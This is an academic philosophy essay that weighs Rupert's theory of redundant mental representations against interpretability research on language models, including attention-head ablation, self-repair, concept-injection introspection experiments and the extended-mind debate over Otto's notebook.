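It is hard to test whether a chatbot has stable beliefs, but easier to test whether a language model resembles the brain as Rupert describes it, with many representations of the same thing acting together. Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model, remove any part of it and run the same sentence again.

The number thesis is hard to check by counting. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) explains that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, because each feature is a pattern across many neurons and each neuron takes part in several features. The number of neurons therefore sets no simple limit on the number of representations. Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features, but researchers choose the maximum length in advance, so the length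 is weak evidence of how many basic representations the model has. The evidence about redundancy is better, and much of it comes from removing attention heads.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues, traces how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others reduce later heads' attention to the repeated name, and heads called *name movers* then copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers knocked out the name movers, heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these heads *backup name movers*.

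Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups compensate for removed heads. They used the *margin*, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John" before it turns the scores into probabilities. In the intact model the margin averages 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as probable as "John". Removing the three main name movers lowers the average only to 2.29, or about 10 times as probable, while the combined contribution of eight known backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response protects the answer.

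McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output for other prompts. In their examples, a later layer then contributed more to the model's preferred answer. They named this compensation after the monster that grew new heads, but it was only partial on average.

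The model's developers had not used *dropout*, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout therefore cannot explain this effect, though it could produce a similar one.

The effect is also less consistent on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models and found that many of the later layers compensated. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes there was hardly any, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

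### Three ways to lose only 0.6

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. The rest of the model has made up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. It is tempting to conclude that the model had a second representation of the word. But if the word's score was 10.0 to begin with, at least three mechanisms could produce the same result:

| Mechanism | Score before removal | Score after removal |
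|---|---|---|
| A backup head adds more | 2.0 + 8.0 = 10.0 | 8.0 + 1.4 = 9.4 |
| The model rescales what is left | 2.0 + 8.0 = 10.0 | 8.0 × 1.175 = 9.4 |
| A later head stops subtracting | 2.0 − 1.4 + 9.4 = 10.0 | 9.4 |

The second row is possible because a model divides its activations by a measure of their overall size before it computes the final scores. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains has a larger effect on the scores. No other part of the model has to represent the word. Rescaling stretches all the differences between scores by the same factor, so it can't by itself lift the right word above a wrong one. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the compensation.

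In the third row, a later head lowers a word's score because an earlier head has raised it, so removing the earlier head leaves less to correct. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, reports that two heads of this kind account for 39% of the compensation in the two-name task in GPT-2 small. These heads respond to a prediction already present in the model, so they may be closer to internal externalism than to redundancy.

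Whole layers can behave in a similar way even when nobody has removed anything. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of the seven model families it examined, a layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when the previous layer adds more. Removing a layer from such a model would presumably also remove the next layer's correction of it, which could look like compensation. But this pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

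Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured all three mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. When they removed the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the rest of the model made up 0.97 of the lost margin. Other heads and layers supplied 0.51 of this, weaker suppression 0.32, and rescaling the remaining 0.14 or so. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Pythia-410M, they kept ten heads in place but stored their weights at very low precision. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 but the margin fell by only 0.54, so the model made up about 68% of the loss, close to the 70% in the invented example.

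About half of the compensation in GPT-2 XL could therefore come from additional representations of the name. The case is stronger for GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test on it with the rescaling switched off, the known backup heads still grew in importance about 80% as much as before.

### Two vehicles or one

Drayson counts two units as distinct vehicles only if the system's own processes respond to them differently. An attention head is a piece of machinery, so the vehicle is the activation it produces. The name mover heads and the backup heads both produce activations that favour "Mary", whether those activations are about a person, a name or only the next token.

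The backup heads are in later layers and do more when the name movers have not acted, whereas the name movers come too early to respond to the backups. At the final step, however, the model adds up all the contributions to a word's score, regardless of which head supplied them. Rupert's reply to Drayson needed units that are distinct for one process and interchangeable for another, and none of his human examples clearly had them. The name movers and their backups are therefore the best candidates here for two vehicles with one content.

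Even so, the two vehicles may seldom be fully active together. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the activations that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names too. On ordinary text, backups sometimes copy names without intervention. Perhaps both groups can do the same job, and once one has done it, little remains for the other to do. The model would then have two ways of producing a representation of "Mary". If it usually produces only one such representation, that is less than the redundancy thesis requires.

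Other findings are easier to describe as one content spread over many units. If a feature is a pattern across many neurons, each neuron is like a lamp in a display that forms a letter. The letter stays legible when a few lamps fail, even though the display contains only one copy of it.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes a less clear case. Adding a certain pattern to a model's activations is enough to change the language it writes in, but removing the pattern doesn't always stop the model from writing in that language, particularly when the language is Spanish and the script stays the same. The paper concludes that the encoding is partly redundant and probably spread over several dimensions. There could be two vehicles for Spanish, or one large pattern that the researchers only partly removed. To tell which, they would need to find a process in the model that responds to one part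 and not the other.

Sparse autoencoders seem to provide more direct evidence, because they sometimes list several features for one concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes one form of this, *feature sharding*, in which two features add nearly the same pattern to the model's activations but respond to different inputs. For example, two features might both add a pattern for colour, one in response to the colours of clothes and the other in response to the colours of paint. With a standard type of autoencoder, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs.

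But if two features add the same pattern, later layers receive that pattern whichever feature was active. The features are then like two buttons that ring the same doorbell, and Drayson would count one vehicle. The autoencoder may also have created the division, since the paper treats sharding as a failure of the method. And the coordination thesis requires the features to act together, which sharded features would rarely do because they respond to different inputs.

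### Does the number make a difference?

To test the coordination thesis, researchers must vary how many representations with the same content are active and measure how performance changes. Two of the studies come close to doing this. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers, the backups responded more strongly, while randomly chosen heads stayed about the same. Gupta and colleagues removed larger and larger groups of heads from GPT-2 XL, eventually more than 140. The margin shrank but stayed positive on average. Without compensation, it would have fallen below zero.

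In both studies, however, removing more heads also removed more of the total contribution to the right answer. The brain scans of hidden faces had the same ambiguity between number and strength. The language model's design resolves part of this ambiguity, because the heads' contributions add up at the final step and only their total affects a word's score there. For example, twenty-five heads that each add 0.1 have the same effect on the score as one head that adds 2.5.

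The number of heads could still matter if different heads make mistakes on different sentences, much as averaging many noisy estimates helps to locate a touch. The test suggested for an animal's brain was to silence half of the units and strengthen the rest, which would be much easier in a language model. None of these studies tried this test, which would require holding the backups and the rescaling fixed and comparing accuracy over many sentences.

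Restoring heads instead of removing them does not avoid the problem. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports on 54 sets of heads whose removal impaired a model's language. The damaged models answered a median of 4 out of 15 test items correctly. Restoring the most helpful of the heads tested raised this to 5.5, and restoring the whole set raised it to 8. Restoring more heads helped more, but the heads in a set may still do different jobs rather than duplicate each other, just as a car needs both its battery and its fuel to run.

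A comparison of models of different sizes counts against a simple version of the thesis. Gupta and colleagues studied six Pythia models, which range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. When the researchers removed heads that together contributed 0.5 to the margin, the smallest model recovered slightly more than it had lost, while the largest recovered only about a quarter.

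Part of the reason is that the smaller models had more suppression to release. But the backup heads also restored less in the largest model, even though more of them took part. In a second test, with a loss of about 0.8, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response in the 1-billion-parameter model, and the response made up for most of the loss that remained after suppression weakened. In the largest model, it took 34 heads to reach 90%, and the attention heads' overall response made up for only about 9% of the remaining loss.

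Those 34 heads were useful, since the model lost another 0.30 of its margin when they were held at their usual outputs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit, though they have not tested this. Rupert could accept that explanation, since he claims only that number matters when other things are equal. He would then need to know what the opposing heads were doing before he could predict anything from the number of helpful ones.

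### What redundancy says about a mind

Airliners carry several flight computers so that one can fail safely, and nobody treats this redundancy as evidence that airliners think. Nobody designed the backup heads in language models, by contrast, but this doesn't show that the heads exist to provide backup. Rushing and Nanda point out that removing a head can put a model into a state that no input would produce and that training never prepared it for. Some of the compensation, such as rescaling, may be a side effect.

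They also offer a more speculative explanation of the rest. Perhaps the current activations encode a provisional answer, and many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. If one head fails to copy a name, that error remains for a later head to correct. Redundancy would then result from building up an answer in small steps. This explanation can't be complete, because some heads with more basic tasks do not seem to have backups.

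If language models satisfy the redundancy thesis, someone who accepts Rupert's view can no longer cite a lack of duplication as a difference between models and brains. But this redundancy doesn't justify attributing beliefs to a model, because several states can each make the word "Mary" more likely without any of them guiding action as a belief does. Treating the amount of compensation as a measure of mentality would be especially odd, because the smallest Pythia model would rank above the largest, although both give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on at least 99% of the prompts.

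Evidence for the coordination thesis would matter more. If the number of active duplicates predicted when a model handles a difficult passage well, the model would share a mechanism that Rupert thinks underlies human concentration. That would still be a finding about performance, but Rupert also briefly considers a bolder theory, on which the qualities of conscious experience are gradations in the number of redundant representations that control such behaviour. On that theory, coordination in a language model would be evidence that it has experiences. Someone who is sure that GPT-2 has none could instead take the finding as a reason to reject the theory.

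## Planted concepts: language models reporting on their own states

Backup heads give a language model, at most, several states with the same content. But internal externalism requires an inner state that gets its content from another inner state, and may also be about that other state. People seem to have such states when they say what they are thinking. Nobody can put a known thought into a person's head and then ask about it, but researchers can do roughly that with a language model.

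### Planting a word

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey did this with nine Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. The company first presented the work in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

To find a pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to one layer's activations while the model processed a different prompt:

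new activations = old activations + strength × (activations for "bread" − average for other words)

The model was told that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and was asked whether it detected one and, if so, what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, said it detected a thought, named the right concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition was needed because a model that had already written "bread" for no apparent reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

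Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable of the nine models, succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength, and the others succeeded less often. When Lindsey planted nothing, none of the nine claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In one odd failure, a model given the pattern for "ocean" denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

### Three readings of a correct report

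Suppose a model correctly reports a planted thought about bread. Call the planted state *s* and whatever state controls the report *r*. There are at least three ways to understand what happened:

1. **Representing the state.** *r* is about *s*. It stands for something like "there is an out-of-place thought about bread in this network".
2. **Taking over its content.** *r* inherits the content of *s*, so *r* is about bread and not about any inner state.
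3. **Biasing the output.** The planted pattern makes certain words more likely, such as "bread" or "yes", and nothing in the model represents an inner state.

The word "bread" doesn't show which of these three readings is right, because all three predict it. Lindsey gives the example of a model stimulated so that it tends to say "love". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then say "love" because of the stimulation.

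The claim to have detected something is more informative, since a pattern for bread has no obvious connection with "yes". But a planted pattern might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by planting the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no, and it did not answer yes more often. He also told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected planted thoughts on 18% of 50 trials, so it was probably not claiming detection just to be able to mention the planted concept.

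Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, independently repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large models whose activations anyone can alter, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They also asked Qwen control questions that were closer to the original: whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, whether a different model had a planted thought, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

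When they planted the pattern in certain layers, Qwen said yes about the other model as often as about itself. The third reading is enough to explain the results for those layers. For other layers, Qwen made the claim more often about itself. Even in one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and said yes about the cow 16% of the time, though both rates were lower than for the original question. So a bias towards "yes" explains some of the reports but probably not all of them.

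In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe similarly mixed results from another researcher, Godet. Planted patterns made Mistral-22B more likely to say yes to the question about planted thoughts, but they increased its yes answers to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" by about as much. The model still did better than chance on a version of the task that didn't involve saying yes or no.

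Success rates vary a great deal:

| Model | Claims to detect a planted thought | Also names it correctly | Claims to detect one when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (Lindsey) | At least as often as it names it | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4 to 54%, depending on the layer | 1 to 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 4 to 32%, depending on the layer | 1 to 13% | 0 of 50 |
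| Gemma 3 27B, at low strength (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 5% | 0% |

The figures are only roughly comparable because Lindsey's are for the best layer and strength, while Lederman and Mahowald average over strengths and leave out incoherent answers.

### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Qwen often reported detecting a thought but named the wrong concept. In 3,542 of 4,733 such cases, or about 75%, its answer was "apple". Its other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. If Qwen had imperfectly detected the content of the planted state, we would expect near misses, such as "toast" for "bread".

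Three further experiments by Lederman and Mahowald suggest that detecting a thought and naming it are separate processes. Putting the concept word in the model's earlier reply helped the model name the concept more than it helped it detect that something had been planted. When they stopped planting the pattern before the model began its answer, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if the pattern had been planted in later layers. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answer, while correct ones came later, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects *that* something is unusual without detecting *what*, and that continued planting may eventually push the right word into the answer.

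Whatever leads to "yes" seems to carry little information about bread, so the second reading doesn't explain detection. It may still explain how the model names the concept. A limited version of the first reading is possible for detection, in which *r* represents *s* as unusual without taking over its content. Rupert's internal externalism allows for this. But *r* might instead be like a burglar alarm that goes off no matter who climbs through the window, and it is debatable whether such an alarm represents anything.

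Macar and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm his work. The researchers found many features in the layers just after the planted pattern that each respond weakly to some kind of change. Together, these features suppress later ones, called *gates*, that normally promote the answer "no". When the researchers returned the most important gates to their usual activity, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tested naming separately by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought. The same change to the gates reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

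Whether a gate represents an inner state depends partly on one's theory of content. Nobody planted thoughts in these models during training, so, as Lindsey observes, the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. The planted pattern is like the lead pellet that someone flicks past a frog. If content depends on what a state was useful for in the past, the gates can't be about planted thoughts. They might be about a feature of a conversation that makes "no" the wrong answer, or about a more ordinary mismatch between the model's activations and the text. The gates would represent inner states only in the second case.

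### The same concept in the prompt

In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they planted no concept and instead began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

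Lindsey's main result held for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models often reported a planted thought on the gaslight trials too. When Singh and colleagues added a separate answer option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish planted thoughts from manipulated prompts.

This control can distinguish the first two readings if the first is about *planted* states in particular. The same concept is active in both conditions, so a state that only takes over that content should lead to the same report in both, while a state that represents *s* as planted should lead to different reports. None of the tested models met that standard. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

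The version with two answers is a little unfair to the models, since a prompt with instructions to be obsessed with something does put a thought into them in an ordinary sense. The version with three answers avoids this problem. Even so, as Singh and colleagues accept, a model could represent its own states without knowing where they came from, just as a person can know that a tune is stuck in her head without knowing why.

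They also deny that passing the test would be enough. A simple program could report an alteration whenever the overall size of the activations exceeded a threshold. It would depend on an inner state without representing it, much as a kitchen scale depends on its spring. Singh and colleagues compare what they are looking for to a programming technique called *reflection*, in which a program can obtain and act on descriptions of its own values, as well as use the values themselves. To find out whether a model does this, researchers need tests on which the two explanations predict different answers and, eventually, evidence from inside the model.

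Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to this. He replaced a model's reply with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered that it was an accident. When he planted the pattern for bread in its activations before the reply, the model more often said it had intended the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Planting a different concept did not have this effect, and neither did planting bread after the reply. The answer therefore depended on the content and timing of an earlier state.

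The model may have checked what it had intended, or the planted pattern for bread might have worked like an earlier mention of bread in the text, making "bread" a more natural reply. Researchers could test this by mentioning bread in the text, with an equally strong effect on the model's activations, and seeing whether the model accepts the word just as often.

Researchers could also ask a model when a planted thought occurred, which isn't part of the thought's content. They could plant "bread" during one sentence and "poetry" during another, then ask which thought came first. They could reverse the order on half the trials, so that a general bias towards either word would not produce reliably correct answers. If the model could answer reliably and use the same information for other tasks, it would be more plausible that some of its states were about other states of its own.

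### States that a model can report

The planted-thought experiments don't show which of its ordinary states a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for these states, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscientific theory that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a *global workspace*, where many brain processes can access it. The person can then report the information and reason with it.

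Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes to the activations in each layer affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and later:

*J* = average of (change in the final layer's activations ÷ change in this layer's activations)

They averaged over 1,000 prompts, because a change that leads to "bread" in one prompt may do something else in another. Combining *J* with the step that computes the final scores gives a direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in the direction for "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", now or later. They call this tool the *Jacobian lens*. The *J-space* is the set of patterns that a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25, can form together. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

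When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When the soccer direction was swapped for the rugby one, the model said it had thought of rugby. In another experiment, the direction for "lightning" was planted while the model was reading a question about injected thoughts. The model named lightning where the answer called for a concept, but did not mention it earlier in the answer. This counts against the simplest form of the third reading, in which the planted pattern is just an urge to say the word.

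They then split the model's usual pattern for each concept into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the pattern's variation, but when the researchers swapped it for another concept's J-space part, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this on 5% of trials, and the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the relevant J-space activity fixed.

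The same states seem to help with reasoning. In a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 such problems for Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using its J-space, but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

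These results support the second reading quite well. The reporting process takes its content from states in the J-space, and changing that content changes the report. The results support the first reading less. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" but also "thoughts" and "imagine". Gurnee and colleagues take these words to represent the act of imagining, but they could equally represent the instruction to concentrate on something. It would help to swap "imagine" for another word and see whether the model's account of what it was doing changes.

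The lens results also suggest that a model can wrongly claim that someone planted a thought but still name a concept that is active in it. When the researchers planted nothing but started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, its most likely guess was "elephant". That word already ranked near the top of the lens output while the model was reading the question. This may not apply to Qwen's guesses of "apple", since Lederman and Mahowald found no strong tendency towards "apple" inside the model when they planted nothing.

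Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged questions with Lindsey while the study was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Such scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

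### Reporting a content and explaining a process

One experiment with the J-space shows how a model could report a content correctly and still report unreliably on its own workings. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish.

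So one state controls what the model says about the language, and another keeps it writing in Spanish. By Drayson's standard they seem to be distinct vehicles, since different processes respond to them. Without the swap, the model would have given the right answer, but not from the state that controlled its writing. Rupert expects a similar gap in people's reports of their own experience.

Lindsey makes a similar distinction in his own results. When Opus 4.1 correctly detected and named a planted pattern for text in capital letters, it also described the thought as too intense and as standing out unnaturally. His experiment supports only the detection and the name. The added description may be embellishment, as may the emotions the model described on some other trials.

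### What a model learned to say about itself

Deflationists point out that a chatbot may describe an inner life only because it learned from people's descriptions of theirs. Planting a concept partly avoids this problem, because the model cannot have learned from its training text which trials include a planted pattern.

A version of Gemma trained only to predict text claimed to detect a thought on 42% of trials with nothing planted and on about 40% of trials with a planted pattern, so its claims had no connection with what the researchers did. Macar and colleagues then followed another model, OLMo, through its later training. It became able to tell the trials apart only after training on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Training on sample answers had not given it this ability. Pairs on any single subject produced the ability to some extent, and no single subject was necessary,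 so the model did not need examples of introspection to learn it. Human text may explain the words a model uses to make its claim, but it doesn't explain why the model makes the claim more often when a pattern has been planted.

Training also often teaches chatbots to say that they have no thoughts or feelings. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, the model's detection rate for planted concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its rate of false claims rose from 0 to 7.3%. So a chatbot's denial that it has inner states is, by itself, no more reliable than its claim to have them.

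Training on descriptions can even change the states a model has to report. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to explain its ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space. When they removed those patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. A model's description of itself can therefore be true even if the model learned it in training. But because developers could produce the description and a matching inner state together, it is harder to treat the two as independent evidence of anything further, such as feelings.

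### When a report counts as evidence

Lindsey thinks that models sometimes introspect in a limited, functional sense, and Lederman and Mahowald tentatively agree. Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate this:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
- The influence must run inside the network, and not through text that the model has already written, which includes any reasoning it has written out.
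- The model must represent the state as its own state before or while it reports it, and not just put its content into words.

He says that his experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth condition, which is the first of the three readings. He also favours a proposal by Song and colleagues that introspection should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. This condition excludes, for example, the results of tests in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations, because Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well or better.

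If a report meets Lindsey's first three conditions but not the fourth, it can still be good evidence of what information a model is using. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has recognised a bug in some code doesn't need the model to represent its own recognition. But the report won't establish exactly what that information is about, for the same reason that Oscar learns no chemistry by reflecting on his thoughts about water.

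Which reading matters for claims about consciousness depends on the theory. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in it, so the first reading would have to be true of some reports. On the workspace theory, it may be enough that many processes can use a state's content, which the second reading already allows. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether anything in the model is felt, and note that the model lacks the recurrent loops through which the brain's workspace is supposed to operate. A correct report of bread would not help the model decide between these theories. If the report also included a claim to be conscious, we would need a separate reason to believe that claim.

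## Otto's notebook and a chatbot's database: representations outside the head

Lindsey does not count a model's report as introspection if the model relied on text it had already written. Otto, the standard example of the extended mind, relies on such text all the time, looking up in a notebook what other people remember. If his notes are among his mental representations, nobody can find out how many representations he has, or how they work together, by studying only his brain.

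### Otto and Inga

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes down what he learns. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street too.

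Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since people are usually not conscious of most of their beliefs. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he opened his notebook. If we said instead that he believed only that the address was in the notebook, we would have to mention the notebook whenever we explained what he does, which they think is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

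Clark and Chalmers support this with a more general argument, which they introduce with the video game Tetris. Players have to judge whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They expect us to count the implant's work as part of her thinking, and the button does the same work from outside her head. According to this *parity argument*, if we would accept a process as part of someone's thinking when it happened in her head, we should accept it when it happens elsewhere.

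Clark and Chalmers contrast their view with Putnam's and Burge's. On Twin Earth, the facts that make Oscar's beliefs differ from his twin's are "distal and historical", and the two make the same movements. Otto's notebook, however, is "in the loop, not dangling at the other end of a long causal chain". Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Twin Otto, who is exactly like Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake, and so walks to 51st Street while Otto walks to 53rd.

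The case for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind therefore depends little on Twin Earth. Rupert agrees in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, observing that defenders of extended minds do not claim that water is literally part of anyone's concept of water. They are interested in which things carry out the thinking.

### Trust and access

Not everything that a person looks up is a belief of hers. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

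1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Short interruptions in access do not disqualify the notebook. Otto can't read it in the shower, just as Inga can't recall the address while she is asleep, though she still has the belief. A guidebook that someone consults once is a much weaker candidate for holding beliefs. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, that the person consciously endorsed the information in the past, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing, for instance through subliminal perception.

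Rupert argues that Clark and Chalmers can't easily do without the fourth condition, that Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past. Suppose Otto remembers how to call directory enquiries, calls whenever he needs a number, and believes whatever the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already knows the telephone number of everyone in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition avoids this result, since he has never considered most of those numbers. But then a note becomes a belief only through a conscious act of acceptance, and that act takes place inside Otto. Rupert thinks this makes it more natural to describe the notes as something Otto's mind uses than as part of his mind.

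Requiring only that Otto caused the marks to exist would not help. As Rupert points out, someone can create an enormous database by pressing a single key, with no idea what it contains.

Defenders of the extended mind can accept that the inner process has this special role, as Rupert acknowledges. They claim only that *some* parts of a belief are outside the head. But their view then differs less from the ordinary one, and they need another reason to prefer it.

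### A part of the mind or a tool

Rupert prefers the view that thinking can depend heavily on a person's surroundings without including them. Wilson (2013) calls this view *embedded cognition* and names Rupert among its recent proponents. It is easy to mistake what something depends on for a part of it. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but, as Rupert observes, that economy was not part of the invasion.

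In a 2009 book, Rupert proposed that cognition belongs to an integrated system that persists over time and whose mechanisms work together on many different tasks. By this criterion, Inga's memory is part of such a system because it works with the mechanisms she uses to see, talk and plan, whatever she is doing. Otto's notebook is a tool that such a system uses.

One reply is that the notebook persists as well, and that Otto uses it for nearly everything. Clark and Chalmers also imagine modules that people could plug into their brains when they needed more short-term memory. They think a module's work would be as cognitive as any other while it was plugged in, so something added later can still be part of a cognitive system. Rupert could answer that something can always be at hand without being integrated. A module would presumably exchange signals with many brain processes at once, whereas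 the notebook affects Otto only when he looks at it.

This difference would be obvious in a conversation. Rupert asks us to imagine someone who writes down the remarks in a discussion and leafs back through the pages before each reply. That person could not hold a normal conversation. He concludes that inner memory and written notes are different kinds of thing for the purposes of psychology, and that a category broad enough to cover both would explain very little.

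Clark and Chalmers would call these differences shallow. They describe Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her brain but who still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. They also mention the robot in *The Terminator*, who sees the information he recalls displayed in his visual field. If Lucy and the robot believe what they recall, then neither slow recall nor having to read the information rules out belief.

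Both sides could accept functionalism, which *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler 2010) combines with the extended mind thesis, and still disagree about how much detail belongs in a state's functional role. We can predict where Otto will walk if we know that he has the address and uses it. But whether he has to find a page first matters a great deal for predicting how long he will take to answer a question or what mistakes he will make.

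The massively representational view is meant to explain speed and errors, and a notebook differs from a memory in both. So one can accept that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street and still deny that his notes are among the representations Rupert's theory covers.

### Ink and convention

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, object to the notebook for a different reason. They agree that the skull has no special importance, and say that thinking could happen outside the body, just as digestion does when some spiders inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the partly digested result. But they hold that a process is cognitive only if it belongs to the right causal kind and involves *non-derived* content, which doesn't depend on conventions or social practices.

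Otto's notes seem to fail both requirements. The ink stands for 53rd Street because of how English speakers use such marks, whereas Inga's memory is about 53rd Street without any convention. Otto also has to pick up the notebook, find the page and read it, which takes vision and hand movements that Inga doesn't need. Adams and Aizawa also use their first requirement against the Tetris example. The shapes on the screen are the ones the player has to fit together, not representations of them.

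Menary (2010) replies that Adams and Aizawa have no naturalistic theory of how content is fixed, although their view depends on one. Adams and Aizawa do list candidates, including the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan, and say that philosophers broadly agree that thoughts have non-derived content and disagree only about what it is. That agreement may be enough to show that Inga's memory has non-derived content. It is a weaker basis for excluding things outside the head, because the theories may disagree about whether an external state could have it.

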